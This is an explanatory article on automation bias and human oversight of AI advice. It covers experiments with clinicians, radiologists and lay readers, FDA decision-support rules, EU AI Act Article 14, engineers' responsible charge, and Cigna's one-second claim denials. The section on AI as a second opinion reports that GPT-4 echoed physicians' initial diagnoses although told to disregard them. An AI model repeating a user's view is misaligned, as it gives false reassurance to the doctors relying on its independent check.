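More accurate advice raises a, but it can also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which recruiters assessed job applicants with AI. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI read the applications less carefully and performed worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one.

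The formula shows how this can happen. In the invented example, team accuracy was 89.5% with advice that was right 90% of the time. If the system improves to 92%, but experts become less vigilant and are correct in only 10% of the cases where it is wrong, instead of 40%, team accuracy falls to 88.2%. A larger improvement would outweigh the lost vigilance. If the advice is right 95% of the time, team accuracy is about 90% even if the experts never correct an error.

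Errors also become harder to catch as they become rarer, just as cancers on mammograms are easier to miss when they are rare. If advice is 98% accurate, a doctor who makes ten decisions a day would see about one wrong recommendation a week. An expert who accepted every recommendation would match the system's accuracy, and one who often overruled it on instinct would do worse.

The expert's value then depends on whether they have good reasons to disagree. Suppose the advice is right in 95% of cases, or 19 times for every error, and a doctor notices something odd that is ten times as common when the advice is wrong as when it is right. The advice is still right in about two-thirds of such cases, so the doctor should look further before rejecting it. If the clue were a hundred times as common when the advice is wrong, the advice would be right in only about one case in six.

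Clues that strong are most likely facts the system never received, such as the fact that a patient it flags for possible appendicitis had their appendix removed years ago.

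## Changes to the display and workflow that are meant to keep experts checking

An expert can correct wrong advice only after noticing the error. Designers have tried to make this more likely by explaining the output, showing how reliable it is, warning about errors, or having the expert examine the evidence before the output appears. In the formula for team accuracy, such a change should raise w (the expert's success rate when the advice is wrong) without lowering r (the rate when it is right). An experiment that reports only average accuracy can't show whether this happened, because the average also rises when people accept more of the correct advice.

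### Heat maps

A heat map explains a judgement about an image by colouring the areas that influenced the software most. If the software reports pneumonia and the colour falls on the patient's shoulder, the doctor has a reason to doubt the result. The FDA has called on developers to let clinicians review the reasoning behind an output, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In a 2023 JAMA study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the university tested whether such explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model.

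In one study, 457 US hospital clinicians reviewed short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician worked on two cases without AI and six with it, and three of those six used a model with a systematic bias. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the image.

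| Diagnostic accuracy | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| No AI (all clinicians) | 73.0% | |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The explanations recovered about two of those points, which could be due to chance. The confidence interval allows for a benefit of up to 7.2 points, but even then clinicians would have done about four points worse with the biased model than with no AI.

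Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. This is difficult with a heat map, which shows where the software found something but not how it interpreted the finding. Colour over the lower part of a lung could accompany a correct diagnosis of pneumonia, or a wrong one in a patient whose lungs contain fluid because of heart failure. A doctor who sees cloudiness in the coloured area may take the map as confirmation of the diagnosis in both cases.

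### Written reasons

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) studied 101 US radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years of experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The other groups received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

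| Form of advice | AI correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

For the ranked list, the table counts only the top diagnosis. The ranges show how the results varied depending on whether the explanation was correct.

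Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept correct advice. They followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with the diagnosis alone, so the figures give little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors. The result is still better than in Song and colleagues' experiment, where more convincing arguments also led readers to accept more wrong suggestions.

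Some of the gain came from better advice. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, it diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly instead of 15. That extra correct suggestion could account for up to five of the 7.2 percentage points by which the group shown the reasoning outperformed the group shown only a diagnosis. The group shown the reasoning still did better after a statistical adjustment for whether the AI was right.

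The researchers also compared the groups on cases where the diagnosis and explanation were correct in every format or wrong in every format, and found no significant effect of reasoning. The percentages they report imply that only eight cases qualified. Radiologists with AI got 90% to 96% of these right, so the AI was probably right in nearly all of them, and the comparison is little help in judging how well radiologists catch the AI's errors.

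The result for ranked lists is surprising, because doctors write lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering other diagnoses. But the list's top diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, while the other formats gave a wrong diagnosis in four or five. The groups therefore saw different sets of errors, and some of the list's errors may have been more convincing.

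### When an explanation exposes an error

An explanation helps an expert reject wrong advice only if it looks different when the advice is wrong. In a hypothetical set of 100 recommendations, 80 are right, and the expert can spot a flaw in the explanations for half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice | Share of advice that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
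| Expert spots a flaw | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Expert spots no flaw | 76 | 10 | 88% |

A flaw is then a strong reason to look again. If the expert found flaws equally often in the explanations for right and wrong advice, 80% of the advice would be right in both rows, and the expert would have learned nothing from reading the explanations. The bottom row also shows a risk, because ten wrong recommendations come with explanations that seem sound, and the expert has more reason to accept them than before reading.

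Written reasons are most useful when they include facts that the expert can check quickly. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) describes a physician who noticed that the AI's reasoning mentioned a fever. The physician could see from the case description that the patient's temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the US threshold for fever of 100.4°F. The AI withdrew the statement when challenged.

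Checking facts this way does not reveal what the explanation leaves out. In the kidney infection example, an AI could justify ceftriaxone with the laboratory result and the patient's quick recovery, and an expert could verify both. A system could also list facts that would rule out its recommendation, such as an earlier allergic reaction, and state whether it had searched for them. Neither Jabbour's team nor Spitzer's tested this. Spitzer and colleagues note that a model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, so an expert who checks them is checking an argument for the diagnosis, not the process that produced it.

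Explanations also take time to read. The step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone. At 240 words a minute, the extra words add about half a minute per case, or nearly an hour for someone who reads 100 cases a day.

### Overall accuracy, confidence and similar past cases

A display can also show how reliable the system is. It might give the system's accuracy over all cases, its confidence in the current case, or its record on similar past cases.

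Suppose software analyses 1,000 scans and gets 90% right. It gets 95% of the 900 ordinary scans right, but only 45% of the 100 scans from patients with metal implants, which distort the image. The software does not detect the distortion and reports the same confidence for every scan.

| What the display shows | Ordinary scan | Scan with an implant |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Confidence in this case | 95% | 95% |
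| Accuracy on similar past cases | 95% | 45% |

Overall accuracy can help a doctor decide whether to use the software, but not which results to doubt. The software's confidence doesn't help with that either, because it is only five points too high on average but 50 points too high for patients with implants. If the doctor alone would get 80% of the implant scans right, the best approach is to rely on the software for ordinary scans and on the doctor's own judgement for implant scans. That gives 935 correct results instead of 900, but the doctor would know to do it only from the software's record on similar cases.

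*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) describes a controlled study with 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy, which the paper calls the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Showing its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident.

The article is about doctors, but its abstract does not describe the participants as clinicians, so the result may not apply to doctors. The display would help doctors less if they already know which cases are difficult. It could also help them more, because they have the knowledge to reach a better answer once they doubt the AI's. The participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system better, so asking users how well they understand it may be a poor way to choose a display.

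In Bertović's ultrasonic inspection experiment, too, general information about the aid's reliability did not change how people judged it.

To show how accurate the software has been on similar cases, a hospital needs enough past cases with known answers. If the software was right on nine of 20 similar scans, its true accuracy on such scans could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66%. The hospital may also learn of some mistakes only years later. For example, a recent record on mammograms would count some missed cancers as correct results because nobody has found them yet.

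The record also depends on the software identifying similar cases. If nobody noted the implant and the software can't detect it, the software will compare the scan with ordinary ones and display 95%. A doctor who learned of the implant from talking to the patient would then have to ignore a reassuring number based on the wrong comparison.

### Warning people about errors

Kunar and Watson tested warnings in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*. Forty volunteers with no medical training looked for masses in mammograms, some of which had red boxes. The researchers told half the volunteers that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half that the boxes could cause them to miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The two groups made about the same number of errors.

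In the next experiment, the researchers told one group that the boxes were often wrong and that they should ignore them, and told the other group to use the boxes. The warned volunteers missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place, and were less likely to report a cancer when a normal image had a box on it. They found as many of the correctly marked cancers as the other group, so they had evidently not ignored the boxes completely.

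The strong warning made no clear difference when a cancer had no box. In those two experiments, half of the images contained a mass. When the researchers reduced that share to 10%, the strong warning still led to fewer false alarms, but not to fewer missed cancers. The lack of improvement in missed cancers is the more worrying result for screening, where cancers are much rarer still.

These experiments may also overstate the effect of a warning, because the comparison group was encouraged to rely on the boxes rather than given neutral instructions. A hospital also can't sensibly buy software and tell its radiologists to ignore it, and the milder warning had no measurable effect. Skitka's students had likewise heard that their aid could fail but still followed most of its wrong directions.

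### Coloured signals for each recommendation

Unlike a general warning, which applies equally to every output, a coloured signal can direct the expert to the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from June 2026, reports a randomised trial of such signals. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

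In one trial, the first group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light for each recommendation. The second group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points, so the added information may prevent a substantial part of such a loss. But the two trials used different models, and the later one had no group that received only correct advice.

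The trial tested the accuracy figure and the lights together, so it can't separate their effects. Wang's result suggests that the lights accounted for most of the combined effect, because they differed from one recommendation to the next.

The value of the lights depends on how the system knows which advice is wrong. The trial's registry entry, by Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes this procedure:

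1. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate how confident they are in the recommendation.
2. The system averages the three ratings.
3. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard medical tests, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if it is 100%.

GPT-5.1 also produced the recommendations, so it was partly checking its own work. This probably mattered little in the trial, because the researchers added the errors afterwards, and a model can often detect mistakes it would not have made. Its own mistakes are harder for it to detect, and models from different companies may share them. The trial is therefore good evidence that physicians can benefit from a signal, but not that these three models could reliably flag ChatGPT's own errors.

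All three models also rate the recommendation from the same written case. If the case omits an allergy, they may agree with high confidence on a dangerous drug. A checker with different information, such as the physical model that screened the AI's suggested settings in the simulated formaldehyde plant, could do better. Mietkiewicz and colleagues did not test how much that screening contributed.

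The signals would also be less useful if errors were rarer than in the trial, where half of the recommendations contained one. If a light turned red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, 89% of the red lights would be correct in the trial, but only 30% would be if one recommendation in 20 were wrong. Physicians might then ignore the red lights, as happens with other alerts, and also stop checking recommendations without a red light. The researchers planned to compare how well the signals worked for different colours, which could help show whether people check less when the light isn't red.

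### Searching before the marks appear

An expert who examines the evidence first can form an opinion without influence from the software. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with 20 students who had no medical training. Each student judged 1,000 mammograms with boxes visible from the start. For another 1,000, the student gave a first answer before any box appeared, and could then change it. One in ten mammograms contained a cancer. As in the 2017 experiments, 60% of the cancers had a correct box, 20% had a misplaced box, and 20% had no box.

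The students missed 21% of the cancers when they searched first and 29% when the boxes were visible from the start. They made about as many false alarms either way. Searching first helped most when the box was in the wrong place, and made no clear difference when there was no box. But when the box was correct, students missed 11% of the cancers if they searched first and 6% if they saw the box from the start. Kunar suggests that once people had decided there was no cancer, they found it easier to dismiss a box that contradicted them.

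The students spent an average of 1.25 seconds on the first look and 0.52 seconds on the second. They probably used the second look to check the box, because half a second is too short to search the whole image again.

Some researchers worry that people will search an image less carefully if they know software will mark it afterwards. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers who expected marks covered less of the image on their first look than readers who had no software. Kunar argues that the new results contradict this concern. They show that searching first was better than having boxes from the start, but the experiment had no group that never saw boxes, so it can't show whether expecting them made people less careful.

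Whether searching first reduces misses overall depends on how often the marks are right. The next table is a rough calculation from Kunar's results. It assumes that the averages of 21% and 29% give equal weight to correct, misplaced and missing boxes, and that people would treat the boxes the same way if the software were better.

| Cancers correctly marked | Missed with boxes from the start | Missed when searching first |
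|---|---|---|
| 60% | 19.8% | 17.0% |
| 75% | 14.6% | 14.8% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 12.5% |

On these assumptions, searching first stops helping once the software correctly marks about three-quarters of the cancers. If the averages instead reflect how often each kind of box appeared, the threshold is about 85%. Searching first raises w and lowers r in the formula, so it helps less as the software improves.

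### Marks that people can choose to see

Kunar also tested optional marks. After giving a first answer, students could ask to see any box the software had drawn. They did so in only 34% of trials. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes were visible from the start, but they raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%).

The students were not significantly more likely to ask for help when there was a cancer than when there wasn't. This makes sense because someone who has overlooked a cancer doesn't know they need help. An optional display helps more with doubts the expert already has than with problems they haven't noticed.

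Some students may have been rushing. Kunar discarded about 14% of the responses because they came within a fifth of a second, too fast for a proper search. A radiologist would presumably be more careful, but might still skip the marks on a busy day.

### AI as a first or second opinion

Everett and colleagues compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before and after they wrote their own diagnoses. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work on up to six cases, the same cases Goh and colleagues had used. A customised version of GPT-4 suggested diagnoses and next steps. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, gave the AI their answers along with the case, and then decided whether to change them. Both groups could also see a comparison of the AI's reasoning with their own.

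Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85%. Those who worked alone first scored 75%, then 82% after consulting the AI. The AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that consulted the AI first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher.

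Answering first took longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631. This difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. All six were in the answer-first group, which suggests that this workflow is also easier to get wrong.

Because the physicians recorded their first answers, their scores can be compared before and after they saw the AI's output. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Nearly all of the decreases were one point out of four. Everett and colleagues could not make this comparison for the group that saw the AI's output first, because those physicians had not recorded an independent answer.

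The physician's initial diagnoses also seem to have influenced the AI's second opinion, even though the researchers had told the model to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it went first. If a physician starts with a wrong diagnosis, an AI that repeats it gives false reassurance.

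### Why the two results need not conflict

Kunar's experiment favours looking before seeing the AI's output, whereas Everett and colleagues' trial slightly favours seeing the AI's output first. The quality of that output could explain much of the difference. Kunar's boxes were misplaced or missing for 40% of the cancers, so the students gained a lot from being less easily influenced by them. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI outperformed the physicians and the researchers planted no errors, so being open to its influence mostly helped.

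Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion, especially when its explanation came first. Because deferring can help when the AI is right and harm when it is wrong, researchers would have to test showing the suggestion before and after clinicians form an opinion, with both correct and incorrect advice, to find out how the order affects the balance of help and harm.

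The tasks also differ. A mark on a mammogram directs attention to one place and may draw it away from others, whereas a suggested diagnosis can give a doctor an idea they would not otherwise have had. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnostic accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards.

A better test of having doctors look first would keep the two opinions independent. The software could analyse the case without access to the doctor's answer, and hide its result until the doctor had recorded an answer. The doctor's answer then couldn't influence the software's, although the doctor might still be too attached to that first answer to accept a good correction.

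Answering before seeing the software's advice also takes longer. If it adds about a minute per case, as in Everett and colleagues' trial, a doctor with 20 such cases a day would spend about 20 more minutes on them. A clinic could require a first answer only for the kinds of case where the software has a poor record, since an independent look is likely to prevent the most errors there.

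## What the person who signs must have checked

A signature amounts to a review only if the signer had access to the evidence behind the software's output, enough time to examine it, the competence to judge it, and the power to refuse. A signature alone doesn't show that a doctor even thought about the case, as writing down a diagnosis before seeing the software's would.

Having three of these does not make up for lacking the fourth. An experienced specialist can't check a 300-page record in two minutes, and a trainee with a week may not know that a drawing should include a pressure relief valve. An engineer who finds that the valve is missing can't protect anyone if the employer issues the drawing anyway.

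Time is the easiest of the four to measure. A doctor who signs 200 AI-drafted notes in a four-hour afternoon has 72 seconds for each. If checking a sentence against its source takes 20 seconds, the doctor can check three sentences per note and has almost no time to look for what the note left out.

### Four criteria in US law

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

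1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or signals and patterns from equipment that monitors the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

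The FDA does not examine exempt software before hospitals start using it. In effect, the law leaves the doctor to catch errors that a regulator might otherwise have looked for.

### Why image software is not exempt

The rule on images depends on the software's input, so software that analyses an image is a device however easily a doctor can check its output. So is software that only enhances an image or measures something in it. The triage and marking tools in the radiology studies therefore fall outside the exemption, even though a radiologist can check a box on a mammogram by looking at that spot, which is much quicker than checking a summary against a long record.

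The FDA can treat software that works from a radiologist's written report differently from software that analyses the image, because it counts the report as medical information. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that drafts a diagnostic recommendation from the radiologist's findings, provided a professional reviews and finalises it. If the program also analyses the image to produce those findings, it is a device. In Song and colleagues' experiment, one model worked from a radiologist's description and another from the images themselves, so the FDA could regulate the two differently even though they give the same kind of advice.

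This makes some sense because a person has examined the image before the software can influence them, but any mistake in their report then carries over to the software.

The line is less clear for measurements. A single blood glucose result is medical information, whereas a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two.

### One recommendation or several

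Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA regulated software that gave a single, specific answer instead of a list of options. It now says it won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that such software still fails the criterion on recommendations, so the FDA could withdraw this leniency. The National Law Review adds that the agency has not explained how it will decide whether only one option is appropriate.

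This does loosen the rules, but it is hard to say whether it makes doctors less careful. The older rule was presumably based on the idea that a list would encourage them to think, but in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice more often when it came as a ranked list.

The FDA still regulates some software that gives a single answer. For example, it would not enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours.

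### What a doctor needs for an independent review

To meet the criterion on independent review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs, how to obtain it and how good it must be
- a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the results of its validation
- the facts that matter for the particular patient and anything unknown, including missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

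The guidance is not binding, and a maker can meet the criterion in another way. One of its examples of software that falls short is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the written report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its users have the time and training to assess the studies behind it. But the users can't see which information it took from the record, whether the developers kept the training and validation data separate, or which factors most influenced the recommendation. The FDA would therefore regulate it as a device.

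In an example that passes, software lists treatments for kidney failure. It names the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient meets the guidelines' criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record.

That last feature, a missing-input notice, would help with some of the omissions that make summaries dangerous, but it covers only information that the software's makers expected. In the example of the patient with a kidney infection, software that looks for an allergy list could report that it was empty. If the makers never intended the software to read nursing notes, it would not report them as missing, and the allergic reaction would remain hidden.

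The FDA also wants makers to avoid information overload by showing the most relevant details first and making the rest available. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the agency emphasizes this much more than it did in 2022. The advice is good because few doctors will read a long technical explanation for every patient. It also means the software's maker decides which evidence a doctor sees without opening another screen.

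Software can meet the criterion even if no doctor opens the explanation, because the law concerns what the maker intends doctors to be able to do. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests. Those tests would be more informative if they included wrong recommendations and counted how many the doctors caught.

### Automation bias and urgent decisions

Law firms' accounts of the FDA's 2026 guidance differ on how it treats automation bias. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions from the criterion on recommendations, and concludes that more software can now escape regulation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Gonzalez and Newberger say the FDA moved that discussion to the criterion on independent review.

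The guidance supports the second reading. In its section on independent review, the FDA discusses automation bias, including errors of omission and commission, and says the bias increases in urgent situations because people don't have time to consider other information. For the same reason, it does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the independent review criterion.

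Some of the confusion came from the version the FDA issued on 6 January. The National Law Review noted that it still mentioned time-critical decisions under the criterion on recommendations, possibly by mistake. On 29 January the FDA corrected the guidance, deleting a reference to them. Some examples in the corrected guidance still give urgency as a reason why software fails "Criterion 3 or 4", but software that fails either one is not exempt, since it must meet every criterion.

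An alert for possible sepsis is therefore a device. A warning that a prescribed drug conflicts with a recorded allergy can be exempt if the doctor can review the warning's basis.

The FDA is right that people need time to review advice independently, but it judges urgency by the software's intended use. In its examples of exempt software, the professional is "expected to have sufficient time and training". No one has to confirm that a particular clinic provides that time. Treatment-planning software designed for unhurried use could meet the criterion and still be used in a ten-minute appointment.

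### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in the law itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the makers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. They can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

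- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The article singles out automation bias in systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as decision support does. But awareness is a weak safeguard, as Kunar and Watson found with the milder of their two warnings.

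As Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the law focuses on makers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A maker can warn radiologists about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many scans they read in an hour. Article 26 of the act does require organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. That support could include time, but the article doesn't set an amount.

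Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before an organisation acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This two-person rule does not cover medical recommendations.

None of these duties applies yet. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* gives the original dates, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new ones.

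| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses listed in the act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the dates, citing delays in preparing the technical standards that makers need to comply.

The regulation also narrows the scope of the AI Act for engineering. Whether an AI system is high-risk can depend on whether it is a "safety component", and the new definition excludes software intended solely for purposes such as user assistance or performance optimisation. Because the maker determines the intended purpose, two programs could give a plant operator the same advice, and only the one intended to prevent accidents would count as a safety component. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the trade association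 DIGITALEUROPE also welcomed a change that spares machinery makers a second assessment under the Act. Medical device makers did not get the same relief.

### Responsible charge

In the United States, a licensed engineer who seals a set of plans must have been in "responsible charge" of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) explains in *Responsible Charge* that the engineer must take an active part from conception to completion, and must either make the engineering decisions personally or direct and control the people who make them. Reviewing documents someone else has prepared, without involvement in the design, is not enough.

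This is a much stricter requirement than the FDA's criterion on independent review, under which a doctor can first see the case when the recommendation is ready. An engineer involved from the start knows which loads, soil conditions and regulations the design must satisfy, and is more likely to notice if one is missing. But the duty applies more narrowly, covering work that licensed engineers certify, such as bridge plans, and generally not the work of control room operators or code reviewers.

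State boards have begun to apply the rule to AI. North Carolina's licensing board, in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), requires licensees to keep responsible charge over every part of a job that involves AI. Evans (2026), in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, lists what the board expects. The engineer must:

- take a direct part in the work in progress as well as the final product
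- have the authority to approve, change or reject it
- know its scope and data, and be able to answer questions about the decisions
- keep records of calculations, drawings, and the data that went into and came out of the AI.

If a dispute arises, the engineer has to prove responsible charge. Evans adds that the work must be reproducible without AI. This should give the engineer an independent result to compare with the AI's, as long as somebody does the calculation. Calculating the strength of one beam is easy enough. If software has compared 10,000 pipe layouts, an engineer can confirm that the chosen layout is safe but probably can't repeat the whole search by hand.

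Not every state has such rules. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which represents the state licensing boards, adopted a position statement on responsible AI use (NCEES, 2025). Idaho's board sent it to licensees in January 2026 but noted that it was not part of the state's law or rules.

### Plans that an engineer barely reviewed

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied these principles in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The case concerns an environmental engineer whose client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The engineer had strong technical skills but had relied on a mentor, who had since retired, to review written work. The engineer used AI tools for both jobs, including an unfamiliar drafting tool that was new to the market.

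| | Report | Design documents |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI produced | A first draft from the client's information | Preliminary plans and specifications |
| How the engineer checked it | Compared key facts with journal articles and searched for copied wording | Gave it a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site |
| What the client found | Minor problems of grammar and clarity, and an uneven style | Misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local rules required |

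The board concluded that using AI for the report was partly ethical. The engineer was competent and had checked the text thoroughly, but had put the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission and had left out the necessary technical citations.

The engineer acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge before sealing the documents and giving them to the client, although using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself. According to the board, AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as a person's work. The board compared the AI to an intern and said the engineer should give it guidelines and constraints at the start and challenge its recommendations.

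The board also found no general duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, though it encouraged disclosure when AI plays a significant role. Its discussion is not fully consistent with this finding, because it also says that the AI's contribution warranted disclosure under the rule on giving credit.

Only someone who compared the plans with the local rules would have noticed the missing safety features. The engineer had the necessary expertise but did not use it to review the plans.

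In this case, the board accepted a thorough check of an AI-drafted report as evidence of direction and control, although NSPE's definition excludes reviewing documents only after someone has prepared them. The decision is consistent with the definition if the engineer's earlier work counts, since the engineer had been observing the site for over a year. But the board doesn't say whether an equally thorough check of the finished plans would have been enough.

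### What engineering firms expect of the signer

The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 people, including leaders of engineering firms, public clients, lawyers, insurers and licensing officials. They agreed that the firm and its licensed engineers remain responsible for the work however much AI they use. The legal and insurance specialists said liability comes from failing to take reasonable care, not from using AI itself, and one public client said, "I care whether the answer is right."

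The institute recommends that a person review AI-generated engineering work before it influences a project decision. Several participants thought firms should also be ready to explain how they had checked an output and which assumptions they had accepted or rejected. They didn't want a record of every exchange with the AI. That seems sensible, because such a record could still leave out why the engineer believed the answer.

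The interviews can't show how common these views are, and the institute doesn't claim that they do. It also didn't test whether engineers catch errors. It does raise a less familiar legal risk, that courts may one day ask why a firm did not use AI to check its work. An engineer could then be criticized for ignoring a good program, as well as for trusting a faulty one.

### Denials signed in about a second

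The FDA's guidance, Article 14 and the rules on responsible charge all address, to some degree, evidence, competence and the power to reject an output, but none sets a minimum time for a review.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the US health insurer Cigna that shows how short a review can become. PxDx compared the test or procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

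According to internal documents the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. If a proper review took five minutes, the same claims would have needed 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It later added that the process used simple code matching instead of AI, and that it did not deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment.

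A refused payment is less dangerous than a refused operation, but the patient may still receive the bill. A denial can be correct even if the doctor signed it in a second. Software can check whether two codes match without a doctor, but to judge whether this patient needed the test, the doctor has to look at something about the patient, and 1.2 seconds is not enough to open a record. That figure is an average, so some reviews may have taken longer, but then others must have been even shorter.

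### Who takes the blame

Supporters of signing duties argue that someone must answer for the result, and that software can't. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) holds that the civil engineer must remain responsible for public safety and that AI can't replace a licensed engineer's judgement. People who could lose their licence have a strong reason to check the work carefully. The duty can also help them stand up to an employer, because they can refuse to seal plans they haven't had time to check. North Carolina's rules support such a refusal by requiring engineers to notify the people affected and the authorities if someone overrules their judgement and endangers the public.

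Critics reply that the signer may have had no real chance to find the error. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they had little control over. A speaker quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that too many people stop worrying about the AI once somebody is watching it.

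Suppose a reviewer has two hours a day to sign 100 recommendations, five of which are wrong, and a proper check takes five minutes. The reviewer can check 24 of them. If those 24 are chosen at random and the reviewer catches every error in them, the reviewer will correct about one wrong recommendation and sign about four. Checking all 100 would take about six more hours a day, and disciplining the reviewer for the missed errors would not provide that time.

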